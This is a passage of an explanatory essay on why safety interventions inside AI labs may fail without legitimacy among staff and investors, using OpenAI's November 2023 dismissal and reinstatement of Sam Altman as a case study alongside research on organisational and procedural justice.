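# Why safety interventions inside AI labs may fail without legitimacy among staff and partners

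## What safety interventions and legitimacy are

A safety intervention is a decision inside an AI lab to remove a person, stop work, hold back a model or restrict its use, made at least partly to reduce risk. For example, a board might dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, or a chief executive might postpone a model that did badly in safety tests or end a training run halfway. The power to make such decisions is usually called formal authority. It comes from bylaws, contracts and company policies, and lawyers can generally establish who has it.

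A board may have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to make it last. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within days, although a law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

Perhaps staff and investors would not accept a decision that nobody had properly explained to them. Or perhaps they had a lot of money at stake and enough power to make the directors reverse the decision, and would have done so however careful the process was. If the lack of explanation was the problem, a board could do better next time by preparing its evidence and hearing people out, but if the problem was money, it should look instead at who holds shares and who else is hiring.

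### Who orders an intervention, and who carries it out

At most labs the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, who decides on releases, training runs and staffing. Some labs add a safety committee or an outside body. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created a trust whose special shares carried the right to appoint a majority of the company's directors. Other labs have described no such body. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores labs' published safety policies, gives one company zero per cent for oversight bodies beyond the board because its policy mentions none.

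*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how labs govern the models they use internally, proposes that a team of technical and governance staff report on each internal use of a model and that a separate, independent board make the final decision. The paper notes in a footnote that an outside board is not an infallible solution, since much depends on who else has the authority to disband or overrule it, and gives OpenAI's former board as an example.

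None of these bodies can carry out its own decisions. Engineers have to halt the training run, and researchers have to go on working for the company afterwards. The lab also needs its partners, meaning the investors, cloud providers and large customers whose cooperation keeps it in business. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They conclude that capital has bet on speed and will not let the labs slow down. The estimate does not support so strong a conclusion. Long contracts make a pause expensive, but partners might still tolerate a short one if they heard good reasons for it.

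Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. They don't list everyone else's willingness to go along with that decision, though they come close when they call a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

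### Authority that other people have to accept

In a 1938 book on management, Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, set out the classic account of why orders fail. He argued that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. They will treat it as authoritative only if they understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to comply. An unexplained order to abandon a model could easily fail the conditions on purpose and interest if the people receiving it joined the lab to build that model and own shares in the result.

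Barnard also described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that people follow without question. Its width depends on how far the rewards of the job exceed its burdens, so people who are barely persuaded to stay will accept very few orders. A good outside option, such as a rival's job offer, therefore seems to narrow the zone, because it reduces what a researcher gains by staying. Barnard separated the authority of position, which people grant to an office regardless of who holds it, from the authority of leadership, which they grant to ability. Someone with both can get subordinates to accept orders far outside the zone. A part-time outside director will often have only the authority of position, while a founder who runs the company may well have both, which makes it harder for the director to remove the founder.

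Barnard's theory cannot show which of the two explanations of what happened at OpenAI is right, because it includes both purpose and self-interest among its conditions without weighting them. Critics have complained that it neglects cases where managers simply compel people. It also barely covers boards and shareholders. According to *Barnard's Regret*, an article on his later thought, Barnard came to believe nearly two decades after setting out the theory that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority.

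Legitimacy is a belief about the body that gives an order. Most management scholars use the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition: a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values, beliefs and definitions of some social group. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy rests on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy exists where people find an arrangement comprehensible or take it for granted. The pragmatic form describes partners well, since an investor may regard a board as proper only as long as it protects the investment.

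*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, revised his definition. It kept perceived appropriateness but dropped "desirable", which invited confusion with status and reputation. It also sorted organisations by how an audience regards them: accepted (not examined lately), proper (examined lately and approved), debated, or illegitimate. Different audiences can judge the same organisation differently. A lab board that has never overruled anybody is probably accepted rather than proper. Its first serious intervention invites staff and investors to examine the board's legitimacy when the board most needs them to defer.

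Psychologists define legitimacy by what individuals believe. *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (Tyler, 2006) describes it as a property of an authority or arrangement that leads people to believe it is "appropriate, proper, and just". They then defer voluntarily because they feel they ought to, rather than from fear of punishment or hope of reward. Tyler argues that authorities find it hard to influence people through power alone, and that willing deference helps them most in periods of scarcity, crisis and conflict. Legitimacy is therefore especially useful to an authority when a chief executive is dismissed.

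For decisions inside a lab, it is enough to define legitimacy narrowly, as the belief among those affected that a body has the right to decide and that its decision should be followed. That belief may not match the body's actual merit. Stephens (2025), in *Legitimacy in the Literature*, separates conduct that stakeholders perceive as meeting their norms from conduct that does meet them. Political theorists often use a more demanding standard. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks whether those subject to a decision could reasonably accept the public justification for it. A board might have reasons that its staff could reasonably accept, but keep them private for legal or security purposes and so look illegitimate to everyone at the lab.

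Eyal and Fu (2025), in *The Work of Legitimacy*, raise serious objections to accounts of legitimacy that centre on belief. They argue that Tyler's account is circular because it says people find a system legitimate because they find it fair, which is nearly the same thing. They add that an observer can infer little about people's beliefs from their obedience. The sociologist Max Weber had already noted that people also obey out of self-interest, or because they see no acceptable alternative. Eyal and Fu prefer to study the work that staff do to make commands defensible against criticism, and they treat legitimacy as whatever makes compliance more likely.

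Their complaint about evidence is sound, but their remedy would make it harder to find out whether legitimacy keeps decisions in place. If legitimacy is defined as whatever raises compliance, the answer is yes before anyone looks at the evidence. Belief in legitimacy has to be measured separately from the result, through what people said or wrote before they knew the outcome. They do support the focus on staff, following a reading of Weber in which the beliefs of the people who transmit and enforce commands matter far more than those of the wider population. In a lab, those people are the researchers and engineers.

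### What people judge when they judge a decision

Suppose a lab's safety committee holds back a finished model for eight weeks. The people affected can react to several things, and organisational psychologists have a separate name for each. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a review of 183 studies, traces how the list of names grew.

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how the committee decided, rather than of what it decided. The idea began with research on legal disputes, which found that people would give up control over the verdict if they kept control over how their case was presented. Voice is the chance to present a case or evidence before the decision. The team that trained the model has voice if it can show the committee its own test results before the vote. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal later proposed six criteria for a fair procedure.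 Decision-makers should apply it consistently, avoid bias, use accurate information, provide a way to correct mistakes, respect prevailing ethical standards and consider the groups affected. A committee that delays one team's model and approves another's with the same test scores is inconsistent, even if it heard from both teams.

Informational justice is how adequate and honest people perceive the explanation to be. The committee does well on it if it tells staff which test the model failed and what would count as passing. Interpersonal justice is how respectfully and carefully those affected feel they are treated. It depends, for example, on whether the team's leader hears the news from the committee's chair or reads it in a press report. Outcome favourability is how good or bad the decision is for the person judging it. An eight-week delay may be very bad for an engineer who had planned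 to sell shares after the launch, however well and kindly the committee explains it.

These judgements are hard to separate. Colquitt and colleagues note that people rate a procedure as fairer when it gives them a fair or favourable result. They cite two workplace studies in which employees' ratings of procedures and of outcomes correlated at .72 and .74. So if staff denounce a process after it has cost them money, their complaint is weak evidence that the process was at fault.

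Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, describe a theory in which a person must make three comparisons before calling a decision unjust. The person asks whether they would have been better off had things gone otherwise, whether the decision-maker could have acted differently, and whether the decision-maker should have done so by some moral standard. The engineer will answer yes to the first question whatever anyone says. An explanation mainly affects the answers to the other two, for instance by showing that the test failure left the committee no responsible alternative. Cropanzano and colleagues also report that people give extra weight to whatever they learn first, which suggests that an explanation is less persuasive if it comes after staff have made up their minds.

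### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that no intervention lasts unless the people who must carry it out regard it as legitimate. One clear case of a decision that stayed in force even though staff thought it unfair and badly explained would refute this claim. Weber remarked that some people obey for lack of an alternative, which gives some reason to expect such cases. A decision fails to last here if pressure from those affected leads the lab to reverse it soon after making it. An unpopular decision that stands therefore counts as lasting, even if half the research team leaves over the following year and the lab is worse off.

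A more modest claim is that legitimacy makes an intervention more likely to last. One fair decision that collapsed would be only weak evidence against this. Refuting it would require a set of decisions with similar stakes in which the fair ones collapsed as often as the unfair ones. Even if the fair ones lasted more often, better planning could be the reason, because a board that takes care over its process may also line up a successor and speak to its investors beforehand.

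According to the bargaining claim, legitimacy matters only when the people affected by a decision have bargaining power, usually through an exit threat, which is a credible threat to leave or withdraw support. If they lack that power, the decision will stand even if they resent it. An unfair decision that collapsed even though the people it harmed had nowhere else to go would be evidence against this claim.

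All three accounts compete with the view that money and bargaining power decide the outcome and fairness adds almost nothing. Every account predicts trouble when a process was unfair and the people it hurt were powerful, so those cases are little help in choosing among them. Cases where only one of those conditions held are more useful.

| Account | Unfair process, weak bargaining power | Fair process, strong bargaining power |
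|---|---|---|
| Necessity claim | The decision fails | No firm prediction, since legitimacy may not be enough |
| Odds claim | Reversal is likelier than after a fair process | Reversal is less likely than after an unfair process |
| Bargaining claim | The decision holds | Reversal is less likely than after an unfair process |
| Money and power alone | The decision holds | Reversal is as likely as after an unfair process |

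Only the right-hand column distinguishes the bargaining claim from its rival. The best evidence would therefore come from decisions that seriously disadvantaged well-placed people who had called the process fair before they knew the result.

### The argument in late 2023

People worried about AI risk were making a version of the odds claim online within days of Altman's dismissal. One commenter said nearly all the anger they had seen was about how the board fired him. They expected that the public would have reacted very differently if the directors had first consulted the relevant stakeholders and prepared a proper report on why they thought OpenAI was acting recklessly. Another commenter was less comfortable with the anger. They said many people had gone easy on OpenAI because a board devoted to its mission had authority over the business, and some of those people were now outraged that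 the board had done something that was arguably its job. They acknowledged that the way the board handled the firing, or doubts about its reasons, might explain much of the outrage.

Before the end of the year, a commenter in the same circles took the rival view, arguing in a long comment that the directors had been in a weak position throughout. Altman had co-founded the company, recruited its staff, overseen its contracts with Microsoft and helped choose the board. The commenter concluded that the directors had only ever had the power he gave them and could not have done much.

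None of these writers could test their claims, and most had few facts. The hopeful commenter was also predicting how the public would react, but the people able to undo the decision were OpenAI's employees and investors. The episode could not have settled the argument by itself, because OpenAI's staff had both a poorly explained decision to object to and a very strong bargaining position, the one combination on which all four accounts agree.

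## The removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

Much of the sworn evidence about Altman's dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that the defendants had abandoned the company's charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, jurors heard from Altman and three of the four directors who had dismissed him. They also heard from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, whose support the directors had needed. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, so no court decided whether Altman had misled the board or whether the board had treated him fairly.

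Most of the witnesses had a stake in how the events were described. Altman was a defendant, and so was Nadella's company. Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had since founded AI companies. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats over the dismissal. All of them were recalling events from about two and a half years earlier, so messages and documents from the crisis are generally better evidence of what people believed at the time.

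### How the directors got a majority

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The founders had chosen this structure to keep investors from taking control. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

Departures during 2023 reduced the board to six people. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. The outsiders were Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. These three could dismiss Altman only if Sutskever voted with them.

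Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He took his concerns to the three outside directors, and at least one of them asked for supporting screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman. (*The New Yorker* later described a dossier of about 70 pages, which may include more than the main memo.)

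Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check what she told him. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati told Sutskever she had heard this from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's unchecked claim about why Brockman had left an earlier employer. The memo suggested colleagues for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether they had done so. He had not spoken to several of these people himself, and said it had not occurred to him.

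But the directors had their own reasons for removing Altman. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said that a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour led to the dismissal, rather than any one action. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman disputes all this. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

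The directors may also have felt they had little time. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival lab, and he thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left, the majority he had waited for could easily have disappeared. Sutskever testified, though, that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

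### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call around noon on Friday, California time, with five to ten minutes' notice. He testified that they would say only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they were not going to get into why. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he warned them announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and called it "a terrible way to execute it". They replied that it was too late to stop.

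Shortly afterwards, Brockman learned from Sutskever that he had lost his own board seat. About half an hour later, OpenAI announced publicly that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" and no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The statement gave no examples.

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. Nadella testified that he did not know about the decision beforehand and that a director should have contacted him first, because Microsoft was the largest investor and a strategic partner. He later asked board members for the reasons but could not get clear answers, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He came away thinking there might have been some "jealousies".

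Staff learned of the dismissal when the public did. At an all-hands meeting that Friday, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." If those reports were right, some employees heard Altman and Brockman's account of the dismissal when the board had offered only a sentence or two of explanation.

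On Saturday Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. An employee who trusted the memo would reasonably have concluded that the directors had dismissed a successful chief executive over a failure to communicate.

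The directors held several negotiations at once over the weekend. OpenAI's executives told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, even more directly than this, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The board also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it, but the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Meanwhile, the press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had then missed a deadline to do so.

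By Sunday Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. It also gave a fuller reason for dismissing Altman, saying that his behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This was the clearest explanation the directors gave during the crisis, and it came two days after the dismissal. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on what appears to have been the same statement. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) sets out these messages and 78 others that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning.

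On Monday 20 November nearly the whole company signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. A sale of employees' shares was also at risk. The letter said that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". It also objected to the board replacing Murati within two days. The most precise count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 per cent. Field gives "more than 750", perhaps because signatures were still coming in.

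Murati signed first. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that Sutskever had signed too and had said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the board's actions. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with D'Angelo and the economist Lawrence Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He had insisted that the old board be replaced by one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on his testimony.

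| Who | When they heard | What the board told them |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Friday, minutes before the decision took effect | That he had not been consistently candid, without details |
| Murati | Before the announcement | That she would be interim chief executive; by Sunday night, "all the reasons" |
| Nadella | Friday, with no earlier warning | No clear reason, by his account |
| Staff | Friday, with the public | The public statement and Sutskever's defence of it; on Sunday, that Altman had made supervision impossible |

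### Why Murati and Sutskever supported his return

Murati had complained about Altman, but she testified that she never wanted him to go. In September 2022 she wrote a list of criticisms, which she apparently shared with him. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others. At the trial she stood by her criticisms and called them "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted him to remain chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared "the company completely blowing up". She also said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

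Toner blames Murati for much of what went wrong. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati herself was best placed to do that. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal, but she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so.

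This was a practical problem as well as a personal grievance. In Barnard's terms, the outside directors had the authority of position but little authority of leadership, while Murati had authority of leadership with the staff who reported to her. The directors needed her to vouch for the decision, and she expected them to justify it first. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they settled this with her before they voted. If she had told staff on Friday that her evidence had helped convince the board, some would probably have taken the decision more seriously, though nobody can know how many.

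The directors explained their reasons to her but failed to persuade her. At about half past two on Monday morning she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. In the same exchange she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and soon afterwards she signed the letter. Her response gives some reason to doubt that a better explanation would have saved the decision. But she had begun planning Altman's return before the directors spoke to her, and she already knew much of the evidence because she had supplied it. Her reaction is therefore not a good guide to how staff who knew none of it would have responded on Friday.

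Sutskever changed sides because he thought the company was about to collapse. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, quotes him as saying that without his support for Altman's return "the company would be destroyed". He called his reversal a "Hail Mary", according to the Observer. He had misjudged the staff, saying in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which may explain why the directors prepared so little to tell them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he also spent most of the weekend off the internet and did not know at first that Microsoft was planning to take in Altman and his colleagues.

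Money is another possible motive. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. In his deposition, he denied that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had worried about losing his equity, but his lawyer told him not to say what it was worth then. His denial is weak evidence by itself, but he also repeated his accusations against Altman in open court while still holding the stake, which was hardly in his financial interest.

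Neither Sutskever nor Murati withdrew the substance of their complaints about Altman. When a lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati testified that the problems with Altman continued after he came back. Both supported his return because they feared what would happen otherwise, and Murati also did so because she distrusted the process.

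### The directors' reasons for secrecy, and the critics' case

Sutskever said he did not send Altman the memo because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. The other directors may also have seen little value in asking Altman for his side. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

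Altman's response gives this argument some support. *The New Yorker* reported that he gathered a legal team, former staff, a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb at his house to plan his return. With a week's warning, he could have started earlier and perhaps won over a director whose vote was needed to remove him.

The directors have said less about why their statement was so short. One reason may be that their case rested on many small incidents, none of them decisive. Sutskever described his memo as drawing on "a large number of small pieces of evidence". Much of that evidence came from the interim chief executive they had just appointed. Publishing it would have exposed her as a source, and she had shown no wish for that. Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, so the directors may have worried about exposing other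 sources too.

People on almost every side have criticized the episode. Nadella said it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal", and Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, says that the directors lost trust in Altman but never won over the company's managers and staff.

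The case for secrecy is reasonable up to the vote but much weaker after it. Once the four directors had signed, Altman could no longer talk them out of voting, and they could have called Nadella before the blog post appeared. Instead of saying almost nothing, they could also have described the ChatGPT launch, for instance, which Toner and McCauley knew about first-hand, without publishing the memo or exposing anyone. Secrecy is a better excuse for the unchecked claims, since every extra interview would have increased the risk that Altman found out.

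### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review had found that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors were therefore allowed to dismiss him but not required to. The review did not establish that Altman had been honest with the board, but OpenAI presented the outcome as an endorsement of his leadership. He rejoined the board along with three new directors.

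OpenAI's summary also criticised the process, saying that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

Outsiders cannot check any of this, because OpenAI never released a written report. *The New Yorker* found that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings, and someone involved disputed his account. Shivon Zilis, a former director who is close to Musk, testified that she was troubled most by the investigators not telling the public what really happened.

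People also disagree about how independent the review was. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but felt too removed from the process to judge its integrity. But Altman had made a new board a condition of his return, and jurors saw messages in which he and Nadella discussed who might join it. The people overseeing the review got their seats through the deal that brought him back. Their conclusion may still be right, but the missing report is a more serious problem because of how they were appointed.

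The old board would have earned more credit under a different standard. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a non-profit's board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He relied on facts that the lawyers asked him to assume, so his testimony doesn't establish what Altman did.

### Whether it was a safety intervention

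People still disagree about whether the board dismissed Altman even partly to reduce risk. Most of the official statements indicate that it did not. Lightcap's memo ruled out safety as a cause. Shear wrote, soon after taking the job, that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI gave the same account in its summary of the WilmerHale review. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, described her concerns as purely about management. The first page of Sutskever's memo is about how Altman treated people, and Sutskever may have had a personal motive, because Altman had reduced his role in the company that October.

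In later accounts, however, the directors linked their concerns about Altman to safety. McCauley testified that they had growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2024) reported that she and McCauley had also argued in *The Economist* that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas.

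Sutskever's memo contained one complaint directly about safety, which concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati later testified that Altman had falsely told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip such a review. But Sutskever conceded that he had known about the GPT-4 Turbo matter only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

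None of these sources is neutral. The directors had lost their jobs and had a strong reason to present the dismissal as a matter of principle. Lightcap was among the executives pressing for a new board, and the directors who published the summary of the review had been working with Altman since his return. The most useful evidence is therefore a private text Murati sent Altman during the crisis, saying that the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi". This is only her paraphrase, written during a quarrel, but she had no obvious reason to invent a safety motive for them.

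Most likely, no safety dispute triggered the dismissal, but safety was part of why the directors cared so much about honesty. They believed they could not supervise a chief executive whose word they did not trust, and that this would become more dangerous as the technology improved. If so, the dismissal was a borderline safety intervention, and Shear's denial of any specific disagreement could also be true.

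Staff could not have judged the dismissal that way, however, because management had told them it had nothing to do with safety. The case shows how employees reacted to a dismissal that looked arbitrary to them, but it is weak evidence of how they would have treated a decision that the board openly defended on safety grounds. Whatever the board's motive, the episode had consequences for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. By the end of 2024 the company had decided to dissolve her team and another devoted to safety.

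### Scoring the process

The board did worst at giving notice. It gave Altman only minutes of warning and gave staff and Microsoft none. The directors had an argument for not telling Altman in advance, but it does not apply to Microsoft, an investor whose cooperation the company needed that same afternoon.

The board gave the people affected by Altman's removal little voice in the decision. Neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to answer the memos about them before the vote, and the directors did not consult staff or Microsoft. Altman talked to the directors at length over the weekend after the vote, but mostly about the terms of his return rather than whether the accusations were true.

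The board's accuracy was mixed. It relied on unchecked, second-hand claims, most of them from one person. But Toner and McCauley had themselves learned things late, and Murati later confirmed under oath that Altman had set executives against one another and had at times been deceptive. The main accusation was better founded than the way the directors assembled it suggests. Staff could not have known that, because they saw none of the evidence.

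The board failed to explain Altman's removal at first, then did slightly better. On Friday it accused him of a lack of candour without giving an example. On Sunday it at least explained why this mattered, but by then Altman's supporters had had two days to spread their own version, and Lightcap had ruled out some possible reasons in a memo to staff.

There was no formal way to appeal the board's decision to remove Altman, so anyone who thought it wrong could get it changed only by forcing the directors out. If the board had suspended him pending an inquiry, it could have corrected a mistake without resigning, and might also have discovered that it was right. The independent inquiry began after the directors had left, too late to help them defend the decision.

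## How people judge a procedure: evidence from courts and police

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without hearing him first, and the company's summary of the WilmerHale review later criticized them for this. The criticism assumes that a hearing would have made the decision easier to accept, an idea that comes largely from research on courts and police that began in the 1970s. A litigant who loses a case is in a similar position to an engineer whose model a lab has held back, because each must choose whether to go along with someone else's decision that is bad for them.

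### How a loser comes to accept a ruling

Suppose a driver claims $12,000 after a car accident and an arbitrator awards her $3,000. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker argued that people in her position care about control as well as the missing $9,000 and the cost of fighting for it. They distinguished process control, the ability to influence which evidence and arguments the arbitrator hears, from decision control, the ability to shape the result directly. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the research, describes how different procedures divide the two.

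| Procedure | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | A judge or jury |
| Purely inquisitorial hearing | The investigator | The investigator |

Thibaut and Walker described several procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority thought the adversarial one was the fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity probably doesn't explain it. *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness* reports an experiment in which 119 undergraduates, placed in apparent conflict with one another, rated procedures as fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the result was binding.

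*What is procedural justice?* presents Thibaut and Walker's work alongside Leventhal's six criteria, which cover other things the driver will notice about her hearing. She would have representation if the arbitrator let her tell her story and took it into account. He would be consistent if he treated her as he treated other claimants and applied the rules as he had before. He would fail on impartiality if he favoured the insurance company, and on accuracy if he relied on a bad estimate of the damage. Correctability means that she can appeal to someone higher up. Paternoster, Bachman and colleagues (1997), in *Do Fair Procedures Matter?*, count polite and respectful treatment as part of ethicality, although organisational psychologists would now call it interpersonal justice.

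A driver in arbitration might care whether the arbitrator listens carefully, even though this doesn't increase her award. An instrumental explanation is that people value a fair procedure because they expect it to produce better results for them. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a relational explanation instead. They argued that people treat an authority's behaviour as information about their own standing in the group. By listening carefully, the arbitrator shows the driver that she is a full member of the community whose rules he applies. She is then more likely to regard him as legitimate, to feel that she ought to respect his ruling, and to accept it even though it costs her money.

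The best evidence for the relational account comes from an experiment that Lind and two colleagues published in 1990. They let some people speak only after the decision, when nothing they said could change it, and these people still judged the decision fairer than did people who had no chance to speak. This result is hard to explain with a purely instrumental account.

People may also use fairness as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust an authority. Cropanzano and colleagues describe a theory in which anyone who accepts an authority risks exploitation but rarely knows enough to tell whether it is trustworthy. People instead judge how fairly the authority treats them, then interpret later events in light of that judgement. If the arbitrator interrupted the driver throughout the hearing, she will probably take the small award as confirmation that he was biased, but if he listened, she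 may decide that her evidence was weak.

The relational account applies only if people care about belonging to the authority's group. Paternoster and colleagues cite two studies in which fair treatment mattered more than self-interest to people who felt they shared a larger community with the authority, while people who felt alienated from that community reacted more to whether the outcome was good for them. This is a problem for a lab's outside directors. Most researchers may never have met them, and staff who think of the company as the people they work with every day may not care much whether the directors respect them.

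### What litigants and suspects did

Much of the early evidence came from interviews. Convicted defendants, including some with long prison sentences, were more satisfied and thought better of the authorities if they believed the process had been fair and the decision-makers honest. Tyler conducted more than one round of interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and published the results in 1990. Those who had been able to state their case, and who thought officials had treated them respectfully and tried to be fair, were more likely to call the procedure fair. They also tended to see the authorities as more legitimate, and people who saw the authorities that way reported committing fewer minor offences, such as speeding, littering and petty theft.

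The Chicago study is weak evidence of how people react to serious losses. Paternoster and colleagues point out that most of the residents' experience was calling the police, and that far fewer had been stopped by an officer or gone to court. Tyler also had to rely on people to report their own offences.

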